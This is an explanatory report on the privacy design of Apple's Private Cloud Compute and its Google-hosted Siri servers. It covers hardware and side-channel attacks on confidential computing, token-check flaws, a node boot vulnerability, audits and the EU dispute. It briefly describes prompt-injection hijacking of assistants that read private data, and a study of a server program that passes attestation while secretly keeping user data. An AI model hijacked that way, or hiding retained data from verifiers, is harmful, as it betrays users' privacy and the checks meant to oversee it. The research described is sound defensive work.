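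The researchers extracted a key that Intel's attestation depends on from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With it they could sign TDX reports for software that had no protection at all. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. In their demonstration, AI software passed both checks while running without protection. Valid signatures from Intel and Nvidia together therefore did not prove that a protected VM was using a protected GPU. Apple's rule about two roots of trust faces the same problem, and its June statement didn't explain how PCC ties two signatures to one machine.

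Two related attacks on older Intel servers, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before. Battering RAM uses an interposer to make several addresses point to the same memory location, and exploits the overlap to extract secrets.

In response to *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025), Intel repeated that its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

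Nobody has shown such an attack on PCC, and its chance of success depends heavily on who attempts it. An outsider could buy an Intel server, extract its key at home and forge a report. The ledger is a good defense against this because it doesn't list that server. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors known to be in secure places.

A rogue Google technician with access to a machine that *is* on the ledger is harder to defend against. Google lists such insiders among the threats it plans for, and it uses several layers of physical security and custom server boards with fewer places to attach a device. In 2024, Google Cloud relied on confidential computing's memory encryption to protect against an attacker who freezes a memory module and carries it off. That encryption should still protect a stolen module, but TEE.fail showed that it is much weaker against someone who can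 watch the module in use.

The technician would also need control of the host. Chuang and colleagues had to modify the operating system to put the data they wanted on the one memory channel, out of 16, that they could watch, and to control exactly when the protected software ran. On a PCC machine, those changes should alter the host's fingerprint.

Apple's statement that it does not rely solely on confidential computing is strongest here, because it concerns attacks that use privileged access outside the VM, and TEE.fail as published needs both that access and the interposer. The statement does not address what happens if an attacker finds a way to work without the modified host, for instance by exploiting a bug in the approved host or waiting for useful data to appear on the right channel.

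Such an attacker might not need Intel's key. In another demonstration, Chuang and colleagues took an application's private key from protected memory. In PCC, the equivalent would be the keys that decrypt users' requests. Putting those keys in a separate confidential VM protects them against an intruder in the inference software, but if that VM runs on the same server, its data goes through the same memory slots.

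The question itself would be harder to read once it reached the GPU, whose memory is inside the chip's package. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it is likely to destroy the chip. PCC's protection against targeting also still applies, so the attacker shouldn't be able to choose whose questions to read.

### Guessing the question from outside

A malicious host can also learn a lot without physically tampering with the hardware. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, studied what such a host can infer from the way a TDX virtual machine uses its memory. Some of the researchers work at Google. *TDXRay* points out that most confidential-computing deployments exclude such side channels from their threat model, leaving application developers to deal with them.

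Their attack on a language model uses its tokenizer. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on defending tokenizers, explains the steps. The tokenizer looks up each word or fragment in a table, and the entries for "Mom" and "flight" are in different places. The attacker first sends their own prompts to learn where each entry is, then watches which 64-byte blocks of memory the tokenizer reads for someone else's prompt and reconstructs the text from the sequence. The contents of the memory stay encrypted throughout. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90 percent similar to the originals across several families of models.

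This result is more worrying for an assistant than TEE.fail because the attack needs no physical access and recovers the user's actual words. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replied that developers can prevent such attacks with software inside the confidential VM, which makes prevention Apple's responsibility. One method, which *OTRO* explores, is to have the tokenizer read its table in a pattern that doesn't depend on the text.

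Apple's checks on the host directly address this attack, which requires special tracing software, because a host with extra software should fail attestation. The checks work much better against this attack than against an interposer, which changes no software. If an attacker got tracing code onto an approved host after startup, the safety of the user's question would depend on how Apple wrote its tokenizer, which its June statement didn't mention.

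### Google's own private cloud

Google runs Gemini models for its own products on Private AI Compute, a system similar to PCC but separate from the servers that Siri uses. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes many of the same protections: the servers discard a user's data after the session, administrators cannot log in, and anonymous tokens and outside relays separate the request from the person who made it.

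The hardware is different. The models run on TPUs in a specially hardened setup, and the services around them run in confidential VMs on AMD processors. AMD's chips don't solve the side-channel problem either, because AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques in that study as known behavior outside its threat model.

The greatest difference is who checks the servers. For Private AI Compute, an internal Google service compares each server's attestation with Google's reference values and gives the server a secret key if it passes. Phones communicate only with servers that can prove they have the key. Google publishes the fingerprints of the application software in a ledger, and in November 2025 it planned to later let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software. At launch, users therefore depended on Google to check its own servers, with an outside audit as support.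 The auditor, NCC Group (2025), noted that the system relies on proprietary hardware and runs centrally on Google's infrastructure.

This comparison suggests that Apple may have preferred Nvidia's chips partly because it would have been hard to get two independent vendors to vouch for a TPU machine. Google would have designed the chip, hosted the machine and made its root of trust. Apple hasn't given this as a reason, and the reports before the announcement mention only performance and capacity.

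The two systems may also differ in what user data they store. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Google wants the servers to store a private memory, so that an assistant can pick up on one device where it stopped on another. The assistant could then recall Mom's last three flights on any of the user's devices. Attackers could also target this stored history, a risk PCC avoids by deleting each request.

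## What outside researchers found in Private Cloud Compute, May to August 2026

In May 2026, a German research team published a study of how iPhones and Macs use PCC, and Apple disclosed a flaw that an outside researcher had found in the software that starts a PCC node. In June, Apple announced that PCC would expand into Google's data centers. The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) also completed its latest audit of how Apple prepares the nodes that month.

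All of this work concerns servers with Apple's own chips. None of it tested a server in Google's data centers, where Siri's most capable model runs.

### Following a request through a Mac

PCC relies heavily on the user's device to check the servers. Dittmar and colleagues, computer scientists in Potsdam and Darmstadt, wanted to know whether Apple's devices follow the company's published protocol.

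The researchers started with a Mac mini on which they had turned off System Integrity Protection, which normally stops even the owner from tampering with Apple's software. This let them read messages between programs and alter a program while it was running. They later confirmed that an iPhone 16 with iOS 26.2 works the same way, using a special version of the phone that Apple provides to security researchers.

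The researchers' test case was a request to summarize a text in the Notes app. One background program receives the request, and another determines whether a model on the device can handle it. If not, the request goes to privatecloudcomputed, which checks the servers' attestations and sends the data. A fourth program supplies the tokens, which the Mac keeps in its keychain, an encrypted store for passwords and other credentials.

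Half of the 14 features they tried on macOS 15.4 used the servers. These included summaries, suggested replies, lists of key points and any instruction the user typed freely. Changing the tone of a text ran on the Mac, as did all the picture features, such as making custom emoji or cleaning up photos. The division has probably changed since then, because Apple now has a server model for images.

Dittmar and colleagues mainly found that Apple's devices use the published protocol. The departures from it that they found all concern the tokens.

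### Tokens that worked when they should not have

A device is supposed to exchange its long-lived Token Granting Token (TGT) for One-Time Tokens (OTTs) and use one for each request. The researchers edited the tokens in the keychain and tested what Apple's live servers would accept.

| What the researchers did | What happened | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Put in another Mac's TGT, its OTTs, or both | The request worked every time | Only the full swap should have worked |
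| Gave expired OTTs a later date | The request failed | The same |
| Used one OTT repeatedly | It worked two to five times | It should have worked once |
| Overwrote the whole TGT with zeros | The request failed | The same |
| Overwrote only the TGT's type, nonce and signature | The request worked | The node should have refused it |

Swapping both the token-granting token (TGT) and the one-time tokens (OTTs) between Macs should work, because a token tied to one device would have to reveal something about that device. Combining one Mac's TGT with another Mac's OTTs should fail, because Apple's documentation says the node verifies that the OTT came from the TGT. The node evidently didn't perform that check.

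The missing check mostly hurts Apple, which pays for the computing, but it also makes tokens worth stealing because they work on any device. According to Rankiteo's blog post *Apple*, researchers at Ohio State University found that attackers could steal tokens from macOS 26.0 and reuse them on another device. A thief who used up the victim's daily allowance might leave the victim unable to use the service.

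To stop people from using an OTT twice, the gateway has to remember every used token until it expires. Dittmar and colleagues restarted the Mac and invalidated the TGT between attempts so that the Mac could neither keep an old session open nor fetch a new token. Each OTT stopped working after a few uses. This could happen if several gateways share their lists of used tokens with some delay, but the researchers don't identify the cause.

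A TGT has five fields, including a signature that proves Apple issued it. The node refused a TGT if the researchers overwrote either of two other fields, one of which identifies Apple's signing key, but it accepted a TGT with an overwritten signature. The source code that Apple published for its nodes does contain a signature check. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that Apple hadn't activated it.

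This doesn't let anyone use PCC for free, since a request still needs a valid OTT. Apple includes the TGT in the encrypted request so that it can act against abuse in the future, though it says it doesn't do so yet. If the signature were still unchecked then, an abuser could make up a new TGT.

The servers did not check the signature, although the published code suggested that they did. Researchers discovered this only by sending malformed requests to live servers.

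### A salt that can link requests

Each Privacy Pass token contains a nonce, which should be a random number. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices instead calculate the nonce of each OTT from the TGT:

nonce = SHA256(TGT ‖ salt)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The salt is an extra value that differs for each OTT.

Suppose a phone's TGT is "maple" and it has two OTTs, with the salts 31 and 58. The phone hashes "maple31" to get the nonce a4f0 and "maple58" to get the nonce 19cc. (These values are invented, and real ones are much longer.) The gateway receives a4f0 on Monday and 19cc on Tuesday, and nothing in them shows that they came from the same phone. But anyone who also has the TGT and the two salts can recompute both nonces and link the two requests.

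The published code shows that Apple added the salt so that a node can confirm that an OTT came from a particular TGT. The salt slightly reduces privacy, but the live servers weren't making this check when the researchers tested them by mixing tokens from two Macs.

An attacker needs the TGT, the salt and the OTT. Apple supplies all three only to the node that processes the request, so the attacker would have to take over a node, or be Apple itself running malicious node software. Such an attacker could link requests by their shared TGT even without the salt. The salt departs from Privacy Pass, and Dittmar and colleagues list it as a vulnerability, but in practice it seems to give such an attacker little extra ability.

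Linking requests gives the attacker a collection of requests from one device, but it doesn't reveal a name, because the blind signatures and the relay still hide who sent them.

The requests themselves may reveal who the user is. If one contains the airline's email about Mom's flight, with a surname and a booking reference, the attacker can guess whose device it is and then attribute the other requests to the same family. Linking lets an attacker who happens to recognize a person pick out that person's other requests on the same node for as long as the TGT lasts. It doesn't break Apple's promise of non-targetability outright, since the attacker still can't steer a chosen person's requests to the compromised node.

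### Testing the model with 40,000 requests

Apple offered no chat window for its server model and no way for outside software to query it. Dittmar and colleagues built their own chat program, which sends requests straight to privatecloudcomputed. Apple reserves that access for its own software, so the researchers had to disable further protections on the Mac.

Apple's usage limits were harder to get around. A TGT yielded OTTs for about 1,000 requests, then no more until the next day. A second, less predictable limit could disable a TGT for one to two months, and the researchers once triggered it with only 400 consecutive requests in a day. They got past both limits by collecting TGTs from the devices in their lab, up to six from each before Apple's servers refused to issue more. In their conference slides, Dittmar and colleagues put the total at more than 40,000 requests, over 60 TGTs and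 about 20 hours of continuous testing.

They used the same program to look for signs that PCC stores users' requests. An ordinary chatbot sends the earlier conversation along with each new question. Their program sent each question alone, so an answer could draw on an earlier question only if a server had stored it. They found that the answers didn't depend on earlier requests.

This result is expected from a server that deletes everything, but it is limited evidence of deletion because the test can detect only stored data that affects later answers. A node that copied every question to a hidden file and never used the file would have passed.

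The team ran its main benchmarks between December 2025 and early March 2026. They repeated some of the requests to check that Apple hadn't changed the model in the meantime, and got the same results. Apple and Google announced their collaboration in January, but the servers were still running the old model. The study's findings on answer quality therefore apply to Apple's 2025 model, not to the models built with Google.

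### How the score compares with Apple's

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on that generation, gives the server model a score of 80.2 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Dittmar and colleagues tried two ways of asking the questions:

| Test | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Apple's 2025 figure, full model | 80.2% |
| Apple's 2025 figure, compressed model | 79.2% |
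| Dittmar and colleagues, model reasons step by step first | Between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures |
| Dittmar and colleagues, model sees five worked examples first | Noticeably below Apple's figures |

Compression can't explain much of the gap, since Apple says it lowers the score by only about one point. Dittmar and colleagues mainly suspect differences in how they and Apple set up the model. Apple named the testing library it used but not the prompt style, which clearly matters. When the model could reason before answering, its score was close enough to Apple's that there is no good reason to think Apple exaggerated.

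On MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, the model sometimes failed to answer. It tended to get stuck in reasoning loops on engineering, physics and chemistry questions, and these loops typically lasted about 22 seconds, including network delays. On biology and health questions, it often gave several answers where the test allowed one.

The researchers also tested whether Apple was using another company's model. They gave Apple's model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek 31 variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill whoever is on the track unless someone diverts it. The four models disagreed on 14 of them. In one, the trolley could hit five lobsters or a cat named Catzilla, and only Apple's model chose the cat. In another experiment, Apple's model refused to choose between identical résumés with different names, and when the researchers insisted, it always picked the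 first one.

The researchers took these differences as support for Apple's claim to have trained its own model. That claim is probably true of the 2025 model, but the differences are weak evidence for it, because two versions of the same model can also give different answers about lobsters, especially if one company has retrained its copy. Repeating the experiment on AFM 3 Cloud Pro would not settle whether that model is a customized Gemini.

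### Apple's response

Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings about the tokens to Apple before they submitted the paper. Apple acknowledged the reports and then clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks on its servers.

This is defensible for the salt, because only a node can exploit it. Apple's reason for leaving the signature check off is less clear, since it had already written the code. Apple may see no need for the check until it starts using TGTs against abuse.

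### A flaw in the software that starts a node

The other finding was more serious. Drinor Selmanaj found a way to make a PCC node send information about users' requests to his own server. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-20685 in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities. Selmanaj is the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry, as Amir reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026).

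The flaw is in darwin-init, the first program to run when a node starts. Darwin-init downloads and unpacks the software bundles the node needs. A bundle is an archive, like a zip file, and the name of each file in it can include a folder path. A careful program ignores any path that leads outside the folder where it is unpacking the archive, but darwin-init followed such paths in one class of archives. A specially made bundle could therefore place files elsewhere on the node's disk, which security engineers call path traversal.

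The mistake was especially dangerous in darwin-init because darwin-init runs as root, with full control over the system, before the programs that enforce many of the node's rules have started. The files it leaves behind remain when the node goes into service. Sentry describes two safeguards that might have stopped the attack. The first was a function for validating the bundles' configuration, but it was empty in Apple's published code. The second was a hash for each bundle, which would have exposed a substitute but was optional.

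Nodes run only programs that Apple has approved, so placing a new program on a node isn't enough to run it. Selmanaj instead placed a configuration file that made an approved program, the log filter splunkloggingd, start up and send the node's internal reports to his server.

Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists what the reports contained:

- the app that made the request and the type of task
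- identifiers for requests, and data that sorts devices into groups
- the number of tokens in the question and the answer, which shows how long they were
- how long the model took to respond

Apple had reportedly marked some of these details in its source code as unsuitable for public logs. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an automated summary of the coverage, reports that the text of questions and answers did not leak, but that the details could still help someone recognize individual users.

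If the attack had hit a node that was summarizing the email about Mom's flight, the attacker could have learned how long the answer took and that somebody had used the Mail app to summarize about 900 tokens of text. The attacker would not have seen the airline's name or the booking reference.

### Who could have used the flaw

Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) specifies "a privileged network position" for this attack, and Selmanaj's version assumes that the attacker supplies the node's configuration. In practice, that points to someone who already had access to the data center's network or to the systems that set up the nodes, not a stranger sending Siri a question over the internet. Few people have such access, but Apple designed PCC to withstand attacks from those who do, including its own administrators.

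According to Cyber Security News, attestation appeared to cover the approved software on a node but not the files on its writable disk that can change how that software behaves. An altered node could therefore present the same fingerprint as a clean one, and a phone would have sent it a request as usual.

Selmanaj did all his work in the Virtual Research Environment, Apple's simulated node for researchers. Apple's production nodes presumably also ran the vulnerable code until Apple updated them, because MITRE's entry covers every release of the PCC server software before 5E290.3. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the entry in May, recorded no exploitation of the flaw, and rated its severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

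In release 5E290.3, Apple fixed the flaw with what it describes as improved validation of file paths. Apple's short notice of the fix doesn't mention any change to what attestation covers. Selmanaj received $150,000, the most Apple offers for this kind of attack.

The case is embarrassing for Apple, but it shows that publishing the software was worthwhile. Selmanaj could find the flaw from outside because Apple had released the code and a way to run it. With an ordinary cloud service, he would have had to break into a real server to learn as much.

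### What the auditors checked

EY (2026) audited how Apple prepares and certifies PCC nodes, with a favorable result. The audit is a SOC 3 report, a standard type of audit in which a company's management makes a written claim about its controls and an independent auditor tests that claim.

The controls are meant to ensure that Apple can account for each server throughout its life, that nobody has tampered with it, and that its configuration follows Apple's published rules. Software does much of the checking automatically. It can also repeat any check for a single node and show which queries it made, so a person can redo the check by hand.

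Apple publishes a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. The April report was the fourth, so the conclusion rests on more than one visit. However, successive reports overlap by nine months, so the four together cover less than two years.

The standard for these audits has five categories, and the company being audited chooses which to include. Apple chose security, processing integrity and confidentiality, leaving out availability and privacy. Leaving out privacy makes some sense because the audit covers how machines are prepared, which mostly happens before they receive any personal data.

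### What the audit leaves out

EY's audit did not cover Apple's AI services, the physical security of rented sites, or Apple's general management of cybersecurity risks. EY also didn't examine users' devices, so the audit offers no assurance about the software on those devices that determines whether a node is trusted.

EY also warns that such controls may not prevent every problem. Its examples include weaknesses that a manufacturer designed into a component, supplier failures, and persistent attackers with substantial resources.

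A node running the version of darwin-init with the flaw Selmanaj found would have passed Apple's certification checks, because that version was part of an approved release. The flaw is therefore compatible with EY's favorable opinion, since a node can be well prepared without being secure.

The report doesn't mention Google or Nvidia, partly because of the dates. The process EY audited also requires Apple to confirm that every node is "authentic, untampered Apple silicon", and a Google server with Intel and Nvidia chips can't meet that requirement. Apple therefore needs a different procedure for Google's machines, and EY's opinion provides no evidence about how well that procedure works.

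### Which findings might apply to Google's servers

Dittmar and colleagues finished their benchmarks three months before Apple announced the move to Google's data centers on June 8, and Apple had already disclosed the flaw Selmanaj found by then. The June 30 conference presentation and the July 31 post on Sentry's blog covered this earlier work, not new tests of Google's servers.

The token findings are the most likely to apply to Google's servers, because requests sent there use the same token system. Unless Apple has changed that system, a node in Google's data center also receives the TGT and the salt, and an attacker who took over the node could link a device's requests in the same way. The blind signatures and the relay would still hide the user's name.

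The flaw Selmanaj found probably doesn't affect the Google version, because darwin-init belongs to the operating system Apple made for its own chips, and the Google version uses features of Linux. But a Linux server also needs software to load its configuration and unpack files as it starts, and that software could have its own flaws. To look for them, researchers would need the Google version's software and a way to run it, as Selmanaj had for Apple's.

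## The public release and what outsiders can check, September to December 2026

Siri AI reached the public on September 14, 2026, when Apple released iOS 27 along with new software for the iPad, Mac and Apple Watch. From then on, ordinary users' questions could reach Google's data centers. Apple had promised in June to let outside researchers inspect the servers there, but there is little public evidence that they can.

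### Who got Siri AI

The oldest iPhones that can run Siri AI are the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, from 2023. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) counts three and a half generations of supported iPhones. Macs and most iPads need an M1 chip or newer. Siri AI also runs on the latest iPad mini, the Vision Pro headset, and recent Apple Watches paired with a suitable iPhone. In early testing, Engadget found that the assistant could answer complex questions and carry out multi-step requests.

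AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger on-device model, fits only on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro models and later ones, and some iPads, Macs and headsets. Other supported devices get Siri AI without the most expressive voices or the more accurate dictation.

Apple planned to release Siri AI in English first, still labeled a beta, and to add languages quickly. Apple Intelligence already worked in more than a dozen languages, so someone with a phone set to French could use summaries and writing tools but not the new Siri.

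It is unclear whether there was a waitlist for the new Siri. Apple wrote in the release notes that it "is rolling out to users", which suggests that some people had to wait. Apple didn't mention a waitlist or explain who would get Siri AI first in the notes, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* reprints in full. Apple did warn that usage limits may apply to some Apple Intelligence features.

### The dispute with the European Union

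Siri AI was not available to iPhone and iPad users in the European Union at launch. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to stop the largest technology platforms from favoring their own services. The DMA requires Apple to give competitors free access to the same iPhone and iPad features that its own services use. Apple may take measures to protect the system's integrity, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate.

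Apple complains in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that EU regulators would make it open the very sensitive features Siri AI uses to any virtual assistant as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. A competitor's assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and act inside any app without the user watching. Apple argues that attackers could hijack such an assistant to steal passwords and photos.

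Apple proposed a program called the Trusted System Agent, which would sit between the device and other companies' assistants and give those assistants the same capabilities as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU before phasing in the program over 18 months. According to Apple, the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, rejected this and every other proposal.

Apple reported the Commission's answer but not its reasons. The regulators may have objected to the Trusted System Agent itself, or only to the 18-month head start Siri would have had over rivals on the iPhone, which is the sort of advantage the DMA exists to prevent.

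The danger Apple describes is real, and it applies to Siri AI as well as to competitors' assistants. Siri AI reads private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out, which together make up what Simon Willison, whom Sullivan cites, calls the "lethal trifecta" for prompt injection. Apple can fairly reply that it controls what Siri does with the data, and that another company might process the same messages on ordinary servers without PCC's protections. That is a good argument for strict conditions on every assistant, including Siri, but a weaker one for letting Siri go first.

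Apple offered Siri AI to EU users on the Mac and Vision Pro because the Commission has applied the DMA's platform rules to iOS and iPadOS but not to macOS or visionOS. A question typed on a Mac in Berlin can still go to PCC, and perhaps to a Google data center, so the DMA dispute isn't about Google's servers.

On June 8, Apple listed the Apple Watch among the devices on which EU users would get Siri AI, but the same day it announced that they wouldn't get it on the watch, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. The second statement is probably right, since it gives the reason.

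In June, Apple had no timeline for bringing Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU. It also gave no date for China, where it was withholding all the new Apple Intelligence features while it worked through regulatory requirements. Apple didn't specify those requirements, but they may include approval of the models themselves, because China has made companies register many public AI services with the authorities since 2023.

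### What Siri AI reads and what it sends

At the June keynote, a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri got the match schedule from the web, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's messages, and drafted a group chat invitation that included the recipe, as Sullivan describes.

Siri draws on mail, messages, photos and the calendar. It can also use whatever is on the screen, and content from other companies' apps if the developers have connected them to Spotlight, the device's search system. In the camera app, it can read a restaurant bill and split it. When it drafts a message, it imitates how the user normally writes to the recipient, including the punctuation, so it has to learn from their past conversations.

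Most of this data should stay on the phone. The phone searches its own index, and according to Apple, the App Toolbox, which carries out actions in apps, also works entirely on the device. If the question about Mom's flight needs a server, the phone sends it with whatever the model needs to answer it. Apple's announcements don't specify how much that is. It could be two lines of the airline's email, the whole email, or the email plus the family's messages about who is driving.

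PCC also handles more than text, including footage from inside people's homes, which is at least as sensitive as an airline booking. The July contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide, copied by ConductAtlas, includes a chapter on analyzing home security camera recordings. This matches an iOS 27 feature that describes clips in words for some subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's storage service.

Sometimes a PCC server needs information from a server outside the system, for example to identify something in a picture. The Guide lists a technique for this called private information retrieval, which fetches a record without revealing which one. In one common version, a computer requests the second of three records by sending the numbers 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. Homomorphic encryption lets the outside server multiply each record by its number and add up the results without decrypting anything.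 The total is the second record, still encrypted, and the outside server has handled all three in the same way. The contents list links this technique to visual searches but doesn't show whether looking up the live status of Mom's flight gets similar protection.

PCC's servers are supposed to delete a request after answering it, but the new Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between the user's devices through iCloud. Anyone who picks up the unlocked phone a month later may be able to read the question about Mom's flight and the answer. Apple describes the syncing as private but doesn't explain in its announcement how it encrypts the history.

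### What a user can see and refuse

Apple offers a privacy report on the Mac that shows whether a request left the device. The Guide calls it the Apple Intelligence Report and covers it in an appendix.

Finding out whose data center handled the request is harder. The phone must be able to distinguish the two cases, because it checks a signature from Apple's chip in one and signatures from other companies' chips in the other. Apple could show users the difference, but it isn't clear whether it does. A developer asked about this on Apple's forum, in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, and also asked whether businesses could keep their requests within a particular region. Nobody had replied by June 13.

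Apple added a permission prompt for AI features that send data to Google, which gives users some notice. It is unclear whether the prompt covers every request to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model in Google's data centers. If the prompt appears only once, users won't know which later requests went there.

Dittmar and colleagues found no setting on the Mac for refusing servers altogether, and it is unclear whether iOS 27 has one. Users can disconnect from the internet, which disables the features that need a server, or turn Apple Intelligence off, which disables the on-device features too. A lawyer who trusts Apple's servers but not Google's with a client's emails may have no better option than to decline the prompt and see which features stop working.

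### What became of Apple's June promises

Users can check so little for themselves that they depend on researchers. On June 8, Apple made five promises about the Google-hosted servers, and four of those promises would help researchers inspect the servers. Apple also promised more technical detail at a conference that month, and Krstić provided it in his talk.

| What Apple promised | What is publicly known | State in early December |
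|---|---|---|
| The complete set of protections, phased in over the summer preview | Siri AI came out on September 14, and no announcement that the protections were complete has turned up | Unconfirmed |
| All the compiled software, published for inspection | Apple had not announced this on its security blog by October 9 | No sign of it found |
| Public research tools | The Guide's July contents list covers a research environment but names no version for Google Cloud | No sign of them found |
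| Access to live servers in a research mode | In June, Apple still described this as something to come | No sign of it found |
| An updated Security Guide, "later this year" | The front page changed in July and August, but no chapter title in July mentioned Google Cloud | No Google Cloud chapter found; not yet overdue |

There is little evidence for the later months. Apple used its security blog to announce PCC in 2024, the research tools that followed, and the move to Google. On October 9, the newest post on the blog was about a camera feature, and the one before it was the June announcement. No later announcement has turned up elsewhere. Apple could still have added software to its public log, or invited a few researchers in, without announcing it.

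If Apple's 90-day limit for publishing a release also applies to Google's servers, software added to the log on June 8 was due by September 6, and the software that served the first public users on September 14 is due by December 13 at the latest.

In 2024, Apple opened its research tools to everyone on October 24, four days before it released the first Apple Intelligence features. In 2026, it released Siri AI to the public first, and more than three weeks later its blog still had no announcement of equivalent tools for the servers at Google. Sullivan wrote in June that the security of this arrangement would rest largely on Apple's word until the company opened it to inspection, and on the public evidence that is still the case.

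Access to live servers would be the most valuable of the five. The 2024 program offered only a simulated node, which lets researchers run Apple's own node software on a Mac. But a Mac can't imitate an Intel processor, a set of Nvidia chips and Google's host system working together. With a live server, a researcher could test whether these components check one another as Apple describes.

Apple plans to provide that access through its bug bounty program. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, reported that over the summer Apple had limited the number of open reports because unvalidated AI findings were flooding its review queue, and raised the concern that credible reports would be delayed. The cap doesn't mean that Apple has dropped its plan for live servers, but the staff who would handle researchers' findings were already struggling to keep up.

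The Security Guide has changed, though apparently not in the way Apple promised. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that the front page gained 45 sentences on July 7, mostly a longer list of chapters. ConductAtlas classed this as an expansion of the documentation, not a change to the design. The entry on the hardware root of trust still described "custom-built server hardware", which fits Apple's machines but not Google's. The page changed slightly on August 14 and had not changed again when ConductAtlas last captured it on October 21. But ConductAtlas is an automated service that tracked only the front page, so Apple could have rewritten a chapter without the change appearing in this record.

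On Apple's quarterly schedule, the outside audit report for the year to July 31 would be the first to cover any time after Apple announced the move to Google. It will be informative only if the auditors examine Google's machines, which the existing procedure excludes.

### A program that passes every check and keeps a copy

Publishing all the software would still leave researchers to work out what it does. In November, Husain and Nguyen (2026) argued in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that attestation proves which program is running but not that the program discards the data it reads.

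They studied Apple Reference Image, a camera feature that Apple introduced on September 15 and that is meant to prove a photo is genuine. The camera's sensor signs the raw image, and the phone sends it to PCC, which checks the signatures, converts the image to an ordinary JPEG and obtains a final signature for it. PCC has to read the pixels to do this, just as it has to read the words of a question to answer it.

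Their argument builds on a 2004 paper by Haldar, Chandra and Franz, who pointed out that people care whether a distant computer will behave properly, not whether it is running Outlook 5.1. Attestation confirms only the version, and users infer that the software will behave properly because they trust whoever made it.

To demonstrate this, Husain and Nguyen wrote two small server programs that each shrink a photo and return it as a JPEG. One keeps nothing, while the other, the copying program, also runs one step of AI training on a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photo and saves part of the result, known as a gradient.

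A gradient specifies how much the training software should adjust each of a model's parameters. In a simple enough network, it also contains the picture used to compute it. Each neuron has one weight for every pixel value and one extra parameter, the bias. The gradient for each weight equals the gradient for the bias multiplied by the pixel value. Suppose three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the gradient for the bias is 0.1. The gradients for the weights are then 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, and dividing them by 0.1 recovers the pixel values.

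Husain and Nguyen ran 27 public-domain photos through both programs. A simulated phone checked each program's attestation and looked for its fingerprint in a list of approved software, and both programs passed every time. Both also returned identical JPEGs, byte for byte. But the copying program had kept about 48 kilobytes per photo, enough for a miniature of 64 × 64 pixels with three color values per pixel at four bytes each. From this data, the researchers restored every miniature almost perfectly, with errors no larger than 0.00000006 per color value.

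The copying program was at most about 2 milliseconds slower in this test, a delay that would be hard to notice over a mobile network. When the researchers removed the program from the approved list, the simulated phone rejected it, so the checks worked.

A company running the copying program could truthfully claim that it had deleted every photo, while still having a small but recognizable version of each one. For Siri, a program written to secretly keep data wouldn't need the mathematics, because the airline's email is only a few kilobytes of text and the program could save it directly.

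However, Husain and Nguyen ran the whole experiment on an imitation of PCC, in containers on an ordinary computer, without Apple's servers or its research environment. They don't claim that Apple trains on anybody's photos. Their copying program could write to a normal disk. On Apple's servers, saved data becomes unreadable after a restart, and a filter restricts what the server can report to the outside, so a real copying program would have to get its data out past these protections. Apple also writes the filter and could weaken it, but every additional change would give inspectors another chance to notice.

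Husain and Nguyen also assume that the copying program is already approved, since they put it on the list themselves. A Google technician or a thief with an administrator's password couldn't do that in PCC. Apple would have to approve the program, either deliberately, by mistake or under government pressure. Apple relies on publishing the software so that somebody can catch such a program, and it never claimed that attestation alone would prevent this.

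Inspectors have a fair chance of finding the difference between the two programs, which had different fingerprints and in PCC would both stay in the public log permanently. A researcher with the compiled software could look for code that computes gradients or saves files, and the flaw that earned Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 shows that outsiders do examine PCC's software closely. Comparing the programs' results on test photos would reveal nothing, because the results are identical. Husain and Nguyen add that reviewers would have to examine the AI models as well as the code, since a model's weights can produce complicated behavior that is hard to spot by reading code.

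Their argument is more troubling for the Google-hosted servers. They had only Apple's June announcement to go on, but they correctly point out that adding Intel's and Nvidia's signatures doesn't help, because the signatures would be just as valid for an approved copying program as for any other. Only inspecting the servers' software could expose such a program, and there is no public sign that researchers have access to that software.

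Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple forbid the photo program from computing or keeping anything it doesn't need. They would allow it only temporary memory, with no permanent storage or outgoing connections unless independent auditors approve an exception. These rules would suit a program that only develops photos, but they would be much harder to apply to Siri, which has to contact other services to find out whether Mom's flight is late.
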